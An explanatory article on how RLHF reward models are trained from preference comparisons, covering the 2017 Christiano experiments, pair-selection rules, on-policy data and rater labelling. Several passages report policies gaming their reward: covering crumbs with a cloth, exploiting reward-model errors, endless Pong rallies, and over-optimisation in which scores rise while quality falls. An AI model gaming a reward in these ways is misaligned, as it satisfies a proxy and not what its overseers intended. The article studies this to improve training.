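# How reward models turn preference comparisons into a training score

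## What a reward model does and why it is trained on comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of behaviour or text a single number, called a score. People compare two items at a time and choose the better one, and developers train the network on these choices so that it tends to give the preferred items higher scores. They then use the scores to train a second system, such as a simulated robot or a chatbot, by reinforcement learning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

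### Reinforcement learning in plain terms

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical score. For example, a simulated robot might learn to do a backflip this way. At each step, the program controlling the robot receives an *observation*, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and responds with an *action*, such as how hard to drive each joint. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems, it is a neural network that usually outputs probabilities over actions, so the robot will sometimes try different actions from the same position. A sequence of observations and actions is a *trajectory*.

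After each action, the environment, meaning everything outside the policy, returns a number called the *reward*. Training adjusts the policy to make the *return*, the total reward over a run, as large as possible on average. The total matters because some actions bring no reward themselves but make later rewards possible, as a crouch does before a jump. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard formulation, in which later rewards also count for less. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35; with 0.99, it counts as about 0.90.

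A language model fits the same framework more simply. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and it produces a response by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text. The prompt is the observation, the response is the action, and the probabilities the model gives to possible responses are its policy. A single question and answer is a run of one step, so the return is one reward and the discount factor is not needed. In the standard method that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model scores the prompt and the full response together. One could also treat each token as a separate action, and the training algorithms do adjust probabilities token by token.

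### Why not write the reward by hand?

A policy learns what its task is only through the reward. For a board game, the reward is easy to define, since a win can earn 1 and a loss 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, training a robot to clean a table or to scramble an egg. The reward must be computed from the robot's sensor data, and it's not clear how to define "clean" in terms of camera pixels and joint positions.

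The designer can settle for a simpler reward that roughly tracks the goal. Suppose the robot earns reward for every patch of table where its camera detects no crumbs. It can earn that reward by wiping the table or by throwing a cloth over the mess, and training will favour whichever behaviour is easier to find by chance. The general worry about hand-written rewards is that the policy keeps getting better at satisfying a formula that only approximates the goal.

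Sometimes a designer knows which events should affect the reward but not how large each reward or penalty should be. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of medical treatment, where the designer has to assign a number to a patient's death. Any number is fairly arbitrary, and it is hard to find out how it changes the treatment the policy recommends except by trial and error. A reward for text is even harder to specify. Lambert treats preference data as a stand-in for an objective that nobody can write down precisely.

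Demonstrations are one way to do without the formula. An expert performs the task, and the system either copies the actions or works out a reward that would explain them. This requires someone who can perform the task, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Judging is less demanding. In a 2018 experiment by Warnell and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues describe, trainers watched a system act and gave it feedback, and the system came to outperform them at the task. The trainers reacted to individual actions rather than comparing them, so the result is evidence for asking people to judge rather than perform, but it doesn't show what form the judgement should take.

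Developers train a reward model instead of having people judge every output mainly because there are too many outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that a system may need millions of samples to learn a video game. Christiano and colleagues say that systems like theirs require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes direct human reward prohibitively expensive. Grading a million text responses at one minute each would take one rater more than eight working years. A reward model uses a limited number of human judgements to score every output, though some of its scores will be wrong.

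People can grade items individually or compare them. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could assign a number, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. One plausible reason is that grading requires a fixed scale, and people don't keep to one. Zhang and colleagues discuss an account by MacGlashan and colleagues in which trainers use numerical feedback to report how much better an action is than what the policy normally does. If that is right, trainers give less praise as the policy improves, and a "good" in the first hour means something different from a "good" in the tenth. A rater who sees two items side by side judges both by the same standard, even if that standard changes from day to day.

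A comparison label records which item won but not by how much. The reward model has to estimate the margins from many comparisons, under an assumption about how preferences relate to scores (usually the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger score gap makes a preference more likely). Comparisons are also hard to make early and late in training. Akrour and colleagues point out that early on a person may find all the options equally irrelevant, while near the end both options are good and mistakes become more common.

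### Once round the loop

Christiano and colleagues train two networks, a policy and a reward model, and neither is useful at the start. The robot twitches, topples and occasionally hops. Software records these trajectories and cuts out clips a second or two long. In one clip, the robot might pitch forward onto its head, and in another it might leave the ground and tip slightly backwards before it falls. A rater who knows that the goal is a backflip watches both and picks the second. Neither clip shows anything like a backflip, but the rater only has to say which is closer.

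The pair and its label go into a dataset. The reward model assigns a number to each observation and action, and the numbers within a clip add up to the clip's score. If the rejected clip, the forward pitch, currently scores higher, the fitting procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower its score and raise the other clip's. A single pair changes very little, but over hundreds of pairs the network can learn what the preferred clips have in common, such as height or backward rotation. It will then score movements that no rater has seen.

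Meanwhile the policy trains on those scores as though the environment had supplied them. The robot starts to rotate further, and its new trajectories contain movements that weren't in the first batch. Raters compare clips of these movements, which gives the reward model its first examples of nearly complete flips. Acting, comparing and fitting run at the same time in this design, in a loop where each supplies the input for the next.

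Besides adding data, fresh comparisons can correct the reward model's errors as the policy changes. If the reward model stays fixed while the policy keeps training, the policy can learn behaviour that the comparisons don't cover and that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Christiano and colleagues report that gathering comparisons during training improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting such errors.

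When the policy is a language model, it can already write before the loop starts. Developers first train it on example answers so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing the text. Lambert gives two responses to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The first bluntly says that the user will be fine and should practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second begins with sympathy, then suggests doing one quick run-through, choosing one or two main points, and resting.

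The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. It scores each response together with the prompt. If the rater prefers the second response, training raises its score relative to the first's. The second response is warmer, more specific and much longer, so this pair alone can't show which feature led the rater to prefer it. Which of these features raises the score depends on the other pairs in the dataset, including whether any of them separate warmth from length.

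Next the policy writes responses to many prompts and the reward model scores them. The reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely. If the reward model generalises as its developers hoped, a user who is nervous about a job interview now gets a kinder answer too, even though no rater compared responses to that prompt. The developers can then collect comparisons between the new policy's responses and repeat the process, or they can use only a dataset gathered in advance. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first approach online RLHF and the second offline RLHF.

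### Where the method came from

The idea of asking people to compare pairs of short runs predates its use with large neural networks. In the 2012 paper *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had a system present an expert with two brief trajectories from the same starting point and ask which was closer to the desired behaviour. They argued that snippets are easier for an expert to assess than whole solutions. Their method inferred the expert's target policy directly from the answers, without fitting a reward model. The expert in the experiments was a program with a known target policy, so the results show that the inference can work when the answers follow the assumed pattern, but they provide little evidence about real people.

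In the same year, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used complete demonstrations instead. Its motivating application was swarm robotics, where the target is a behaviour of the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get. The system demonstrates a new policy, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the system updates its estimate of what the expert values before choosing the next policy to show. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to produce a competent policy on two small test problems, one a simulation of cancer treatment. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, so their later system included an explicit model of the user's mistakes.

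This earlier work was small in scale and estimated quality with simple weighted sums of features. Christiano and colleagues kept the basic cycle from Akrour's group and the short clips from Wilson's, and used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model. The clips made comparisons faster to collect. In their 2017 experiments, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole trajectories, with less than ten times as many hours of human effort.

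Ziegler and colleagues extended the approach to text in 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues to following instructions in 2022. The 2022 work produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, and Lambert treats its recipe as canonical: train on example answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, then run reinforcement learning on the scores.

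In 2026, learned preference scores are one of several parts of language-model training. Lambert thinks most current innovation is in reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they take little compute, are consistent, and give the policy fewer errors to exploit. It keeps learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly cannot check.

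## Choosing which clips and responses to compare

Raters see very little of what a policy does. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Developers therefore have to choose which pairs to show raters. Their choice affects how much the reward model learns from each label and which kinds of behaviour it can score accurately.

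### The 2017 experiments

To check their results against a known answer, Christiano and colleagues began with tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the system. Eight were simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged "hopper" travel to the right or keeping a pendulum upright. The other seven were Atari video games. The researchers also removed less obvious clues by blacking out the score display in the games and letting runs continue after a robot fell over. If falling had ended the run, the policy could have learned from the ending that falling was bad.

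Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For reference, the researchers also trained policies on the real reward, and on synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with more real reward.

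With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched policies trained on the real reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. They were clearly better on one task, a walking robot called Ant, apparently because raters were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than with the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned scores were easier to train on, since the reward model gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. The human results come from a single run per task, and one researcher labelled two of the tasks himself, so small differences between human and synthetic labels don't mean much.

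Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 human labels per game. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match the real reward or come close. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Synthetic labels eventually worked, and the researchers think short clips of Qbert may be confusing to watch. Confusing clips don't explain the shortfall in Breakout, where the policy scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels, and never caught up with the real reward even though the synthetic labels contained no mistakes.

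In Enduro, a racing game, policies trained on human labels did better than policies trained on the game's own reward. A policy that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely receives the game's reward for overtaking. Raters preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, which gave the policy a training signal much earlier.

The researchers then tried behaviours that had no reward function. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Another robot learned from 800 comparisons to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to stay level with the traffic, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers labelled these clips themselves and judged the results by watching videos, so these tests show that the method can produce a requested behaviour but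 don't measure how well it does so.

### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These tests used synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game, so they measure how much a reward model can learn from a label when the rater never makes a mistake.

On the robot tasks, performance dropped sharply when single frames replaced clips, and getting the same result would have required many more comparisons. In general, comparing longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, as expected, since neighbouring frames look alike and a single label covers all of them.

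The best clip length also depends on how raters spend their time. With a very short clip, raters spend most of their time working out what is happening, so shortening it further saves almost no time. Above a certain length, judging time grows in proportion to clip length, so each extra second of clip adds the same amount of judging time but provides less new information. The researchers tried to use the shortest clip for which judging time was already growing in proportion to length, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games.

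The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, which the program supplied, instead of comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information. This is probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the totals hard to predict. To predict a comparison, the model only has to get the order right. In the Atari games, the researchers limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which removed most of this difficulty, and neither kind of label was consistently better. So comparisons can have an advantage even without inconsistent human grading.

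### Clips that start in different places

In 2012, Wilson and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories that started from the same state. Christiano and colleagues cut their clips out of ordinary runs, so the two clips in a pair usually started from different states. They had little choice, because a robot with many joints has a vast number of conceivable positions and could never reach most of those that a program would pick at random.

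When two clips start from different positions, it can be unclear what the rater should compare. Suppose one clip shows a robot that starts upright and at full speed, then stumbles, and the other shows a robot that starts face down and gets halfway up. A rater might choose the first because that robot ends up in a better position, or the second because that robot improved more from where it started.

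To settle this, the instructions told contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened, counting only events they could see. For the games, contractors were to ignore the player's remaining lives and level, and to treat a clip as average play if the player was already dead when it began. The method worked on most tasks even though the contractors knew nothing about the algorithm. But raters still had to imagine what average play would look like, and two raters could imagine it differently.

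### Picking pairs by disagreement

Labels cost about as much as computing in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated $25 of computing for an Atari run and $36 of labour, at the US minimum wage, for 5,000 labels. They tried to get more out of each label by choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed:

1. Train three reward models on the comparisons collected so far. Each gets its own random resample of the dataset, in which some comparisons appear more than once and others are missing.
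2. Draw ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as the raters will label.
3. Ask each reward model for the probability that a rater would prefer the first clip of each pair.
4. Compute the variance of the three probabilities, and send raters the pairs for which it is highest.

Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5 each for another. Both pairs average 0.5, but the variance is about 0.11 for the first and zero for the second, so the rule picks the first. The models have learned different things from similar data, and a label for the first pair would show which of them is wrong. For the second pair, all three predict that either clip is equally likely to be preferred, perhaps because the robot lies still in both, so a label would change the models very little.

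On some tasks this selection did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call the variance a crude approximation and don't say exactly what went wrong. The labels in this test were synthetic, so clips that confuse human labelers can't be the explanation. Three models may be too few to measure disagreement reliably. The rule also ignores whether the policy will do anything like the disputed clips again. Because it ranks pairs one by one, it could also fill a batch with nearly identical clips of the same fall.

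A better rule would choose comparisons by how useful their answers are likely to be. Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal query as the one with the greatest expected information gain, so its answer should reduce uncertainty the most. Christiano and colleagues mention a related standard, the expected value of the information, but leave it to future work.

### When to collect the labels

The strangest result came from a test in which the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, from an untrained policy, and then trained on the resulting scores without asking for any more. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player often misses the ball and rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that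 missing is bad but very little about how to win a point.

In the full method, labelling continued throughout training but slowed down. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate after *T* frames of training was proportional to

2,000,000 / (*T* + 2,000,000),

which means it had halved by two million frames and fallen to a third by four million. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and kept some labels for behaviour that only appeared later. For the Atari games, the system trained the reward model on just the latest 3,000 labels, so that new comparisons wouldn't be swamped by old ones.

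### Which model writes the responses

Developers of language models face the same timing problem, and they also have to choose which models' responses to compare. Any language model can write a response to a prompt, and public datasets contain responses from many models. Robotics researchers rarely have this choice because their clips normally come from the policy in training.

Lambert says that the best comparisons are "on-policy", meaning that the responses come from the current family of models, though not necessarily the latest version. Models write differently, and a reward model needs to be accurate on the kind of text produced by the policy it will score. He adds that there is little public documentation of this need, though several companies have reported that repeated rounds of collection and training helped. Llama 2, for instance, went through 14 stages of data collection.

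Repeated rounds are hard to organise. In Lambert's account, a typical contract with a labelling company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, and the developers hope to see their model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If they can't train on each batch as it arrives, raters spend the last weeks comparing responses from a model the developers no longer have much confidence in.

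Some of the direct evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model and instead adjusts the policy itself to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train the language model EuroLLM-9B on its own responses and reported improvements in 10 of 14 settings. When the responses came from a different model, aya-3B, the largest gain over the starting model was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative.

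Responses from another model sometimes work better than the policy's own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a version of Mistral-7B with little training beyond pretraining learned more from pairs written by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through instruction training, did worse when trained on the outside pairs. Plausibly, a weak model can gain a lot from seeing better answers, whereas a model that already writes good answers mostly needs to learn which of its own are better. Both experiments trained the policy directly, so they are only indirect evidence about what a reward model needs.

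### Why old comparisons lose value

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the problem remains even with unlimited data. A reward model can't reproduce human preferences perfectly for every possible text. Fitting makes it as accurate as possible on the responses in its dataset, but less accurate on other text. If those responses came from the starting policy, the reward model is most accurate on text that the policy writes less and less often as training proceeds. More comparisons from the starting policy only improve the fit to the same kind of text.

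Suppose a summariser starts out writing very short summaries, and raters usually prefer the longer of two. The reward model learns to score longer summaries higher, which is right for summaries that short. Training then makes the summaries longer, until the extra sentences are padding. The old comparisons contain no padded summaries, so the reward model can't learn from them when to stop rewarding length.

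The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues tried to do without by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy would still be likely to write. The weight is

*w* = [π<sub>now</sub>(preferred) × π<sub>now</sub>(rejected)] / [π<sub>start</sub>(preferred) × π<sub>start</sub>(rejected)],

where π<sub>now</sub> and π<sub>start</sub> are the probabilities that the current and the starting policy give to a response. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts six times. The researchers pause reinforcement learning, refit the reward model with these weights, and continue.

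They tested this on summarisation, using a large reward model in place of human raters. A policy based on Pythia 1B, a small language model, beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training. Refitting the reward model once raised that to 71.4%, and refitting it twice raised it to 73.6%. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% with two refits. On a chatbot dataset, the same model's win rate rose less, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

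It isn't clear how much of this came from the weights, so the evidence that reweighting can restore the value of old comparisons is less convincing than the researchers' account of why they lose it. At each refit, the researchers also changed the KL penalty, the deduction that keeps the policy close to a reference model, to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting one. In a separate single-run test, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty gave 67.5%, and the full method with one refit gave 68.6%, so almost all of the first improvement could have come from letting the policy move further. A second refit raised the figure to 71.7%. The weights were also very weak in practice. Raw weights vary enormously for long responses, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which on its own turns a weight of a million into about 1.01.

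The evidence for collecting new comparisons is stronger. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly retrained reward models on updated feedback in a simulated benchmark. Over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while independently judged quality falls, tended to shrink from round to round. But with some ways of initialising the policy for the next round, the policy often failed to recover from over-optimisation in the first round, even with fresh data.

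The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, collecting one comparison for each. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. The experiment had four versions:

- **Offline:** every response came from the starting policy.
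- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, the system trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch on all the data so far, and the new policy wrote the next set of responses.
- **Online:** the system updated both networks after every 64 comparisons, so the responses were always nearly up to date.
- **Online with selection:** as above, but the system also chose pairs on which its estimates disagreed.

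All three alternatives did much better than offline collection. The version with selection needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would grow to a thousandfold at a million comparisons, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well past the data.

Fresh responses account for only part of the tenfold gain. The online versions also trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, and they added a small positive constant to every training signal. Without that constant, performance eventually collapsed. The same simulator provided the labels and evaluated the final policies, so real raters might not reward the same improvements. Real raters also couldn't easily label batches of 64 without delaying training.

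### How many responses, and how different

Asghari and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt. At each step, the policy chose at random among the five most likely next tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, because always picking the most likely one would have made all 16 responses identical. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the system sent one for labelling.

The selection rule was a larger version of the one from 2017, which used three separate reward models. The researchers attached 100 small networks to one language model, and each network produced its own score. This added well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each network included a random component that training never changed, which kept the scores different until training on comparisons brought them closer. The system computed 100 preference probabilities for every pair and chose the pair whose probabilities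 had the highest variance.

One example prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from fruit and vegetables is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which a rater could only choose between by style. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which required the rater to decide which label was correct. Selecting informative pairs clearly improved results here, whereas selection had produced mixed results in 2017. Using 100 estimates instead of three may be part of the reason.

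Zhao and Jun (2026) instead argue, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, that labels should go to near-ties, pairs where the expected score gap between the two responses is small. Their goal is a model that predicts the winner of every pair correctly. Suppose the model is sure that response A is better than response B, but very unsure by how much. Labeling that pair wouldn't help, since the prediction is already right. Another pair might have a much narrower range of plausible score gaps, but if that range includes zero, the winner is still in doubt. A rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain score gap would label the first pair, while Zhao and Jun's rule would label the second.

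Near-ties have an obvious drawback, which is that two responses can be close because they say the same thing. The Bradley–Terry model gives a way to balance the two concerns. If *p* is the probability that a rater prefers the first response, and *z* is the difference between the two responses' features (the internal numbers from which the model computes its score), then the information in one label grows with

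*p*(1 − *p*) × *z*².

The first factor is 0.25 for an even pair and falls to about 0.05 when *p* is 0.95, because the outcome is then nearly certain. The second factor is close to zero for two versions of the same sentence. The most useful pairs therefore differ in substance but are not too lopsided. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use selection rules based on this kind of measure and similarly recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward, spread widely over the kinds of response the model might score. They also found that labelling became more efficient when raters could compare responses to different prompts.

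In the broadest experiment on pair selection, pairs with large gaps did better than this reasoning suggests. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses to each prompt from 30 open-weight models of very different sizes and tried nine rules for choosing two of them. A judge model, in place of human raters, graded the chosen responses on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and, separately, a policy with DPO. The table gives the gains for seven of the rules, in percentage points over the same untrained starting model.

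| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, accuracy benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best and worst, after grading all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, no grading | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that are both probably good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
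| Largest gap that is still plausible | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Pairing two good responses did worse than choosing at random, for both uses. Methods of that type come from problems where each choice carries a penalty and the aim is to find the best option quickly. They did find good responses, but pairing those responses with each other produces a dataset with few clear contrasts. Melikidze and colleagues think that large gaps in quality help because the labels are less noisy. Most of the gain for policies came from two of the four benchmarks, one on truthfulness and one where a judge model compares responses. The rule in the last row did no better than random choice on tests of following precise instructions.

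Results with the two Qwen models show that a policy and a reward model can need different data. Always preferring the larger model's response produced the best policy in the table and by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity. If the same model always wins, a reward model can predict every label by recognising that model's style, which doesn't help it rank responses from other sources. Random pairs worked quite well for reward models, scoring within two points of the "most uncertain" rule, a difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise.

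Large gaps seem to help less when one model wrote all the candidates. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) sampled six responses per prompt from the model before training it. In several cases, DPO worked better with a random pair of these responses than with the best and the worst.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much the same when the policy kept writing new responses during training. Their method first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest estimated score gap. They tested it on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, with labels from several reward models and judge models. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They suggest that selection adds little because new responses from the current policy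 are already so relevant.

This contradicts the DeepMind result less directly than it might seem. Oh and colleagues describe their method as uncertainty-based, but its last step selects for large gaps rather than disagreement between estimates. They also trained the policy without a separate reward model, an approach that Asghari and colleagues tried and found uncompetitive. Nobody has yet tested both selection rules on the same policy with the same raters.

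Selection did help Oh and colleagues in one case, when they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points, depending on which model supplied the labels. With selected pairs, accuracy barely changed. The stronger models rarely collapsed even with random pairs, so they had much less to gain from selection.

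Developers can also create pairs with a known difference instead of searching for them. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter *g*. The developer gives a model the full request, then the same request without the rule about the letter. The first poem becomes the preferred response and the second the rejected one, and both go into the dataset under the full request. The pair needs no rater, as long as the model followed the rule the first time.

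## Collecting labels from people and from models

To turn a selected pair into a comparison, a human rater or a judge model usually decides which item is better, though some labels come from users' clicks or from programs that check answers. These sources make different mistakes, and a reward model can learn the mistakes along with the preferences.

### What a rater can answer

In the simplest format, a rater reads a prompt and two responses, or watches two clips, and has to pick one. Other formats allow a fuller answer.

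| Format | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which item won | The margin, and whether the rater had any real preference |
| Choice with a tie | Which pairs seemed equal | The margin when one item wins |
| "Cannot compare" or "neither is valid" | That the pair is unsuitable | Any order between the two |
| Graded strength | The winner and a rough margin | Whether either item is any good |
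| Ranking of several responses | The order of all of them | The margins between neighbours |
| Separate ratings for each quality | The level of each response | How the rater would trade one quality against another |

A tie and a failure to compare mean different things. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. If both clips show a robot lying still, a tie is informative because the two should get similar scores. If the rater can't tell what is happening in one of the clips, the pair gives no information about either score, and the researchers left such pairs out of the dataset.

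Graded scales differ mainly in whether they allow a tie. Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie at the centre and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that had no tie, so raters had to prefer one response. Anthropic's researchers reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training, as most developers do.

Ranking is a quick way to get many labelled pairs. A rater who puts *K* responses in order has labelled *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs aren't independent. If the rater misreads one response out of nine, up to eight pairs can be wrong. A ranking also hides inconsistency, since a rater who would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons can't express that in a single list.

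Relative labels, such as rankings, don't show whether the preferred response is good. As Lambert points out, it may only be less wrong than the other. This matters most for safety, where both responses to a prompt may be fine or both may be dangerous. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) evaluated chatbots for harmlessness by having people rate each response separately as harmless or harmful, because so many were equally safe that ranking them was difficult.

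Researchers can turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one, but people seem to agree less when they rate responses than when they compare them directly. In an image-quality experiment, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five people compare images directly and five people rate them from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of the direct comparisons and 52.7% of the converted ones. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Direct comparison had a modest advantage, which may not carry over to judgements of text.

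Developers can also ask raters to judge each quality separately. Anthropic collected one set of comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful and honest response and another in which they chose the safer one. A polite refusal could be the safer response but the less helpful one. Raters who give only one overall verdict have to resolve that conflict themselves, largely according to their instructions.

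### The InstructGPT labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT project through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. The researchers asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank responses, then compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the writing. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

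A contractor first went through the responses to a prompt one at a time, giving each an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all four to nine responses, and the interface encouraged ties where two seemed equally good. The researchers trained the reward model on the rankings and dropped the ties.

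The instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless responses. For instance, a response shouldn't assume that "football" means American football, and a polite reply to an email shouldn't invent a reason for declining. When the criteria conflicted, contractors labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead, so they judged the finished model by different priorities from those used to train its reward model. They also revised the instructions during the project. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, OpenAI published the full evaluation instructions and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy.

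The reward model's training set covered 33,207 prompts. OpenAI's customers wrote 26,584 of them and the contractors wrote the rest. Each prompt had 6 to 36 pairs, so the total was about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties were removed. About 96% of the text was in English.

Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To see what this implies, suppose that every rater picks the better response with the same probability *p* and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree with probability

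*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

either because both are right or because both are wrong. Setting this equal to 0.726 gives a *p* of about 0.84, so roughly one label in six would be wrong. In practice the errors aren't spread so evenly, since raters presumably agree on nearly all the lopsided pairs and are close to guessing on the near-ties.

A second group of contractors, who had taken no screening test and labelled no training data, agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. So the screening doesn't seem to have produced the agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other raters, at least within this small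 pool.

To save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, so the dataset doesn't show which pairs the contractors would have disagreed about.

### HelpSteer3 and its agreement figure

Newer datasets often include several labels per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Seventeen language models wrote the responses. Raters needed a relevant degree to label science questions, software engineering experience to label code, and fluency in the language to label responses in any of 13 languages besides English. They could search the web but not use a language model.

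Three to five raters labelled each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". The scale had no option for a tie, but raters could mark both responses as invalid. They explained each choice in a sentence or two.

NVIDIA's researchers reported agreement of 0.890 on weighted Cohen's kappa, a similar measure that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. They calculated it after filtering the labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the InstructGPT figure, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if raters had only two, equally common answers. For each pair, they kept the three labels that were closest together, and they dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart or if any rater had called the responses invalid.

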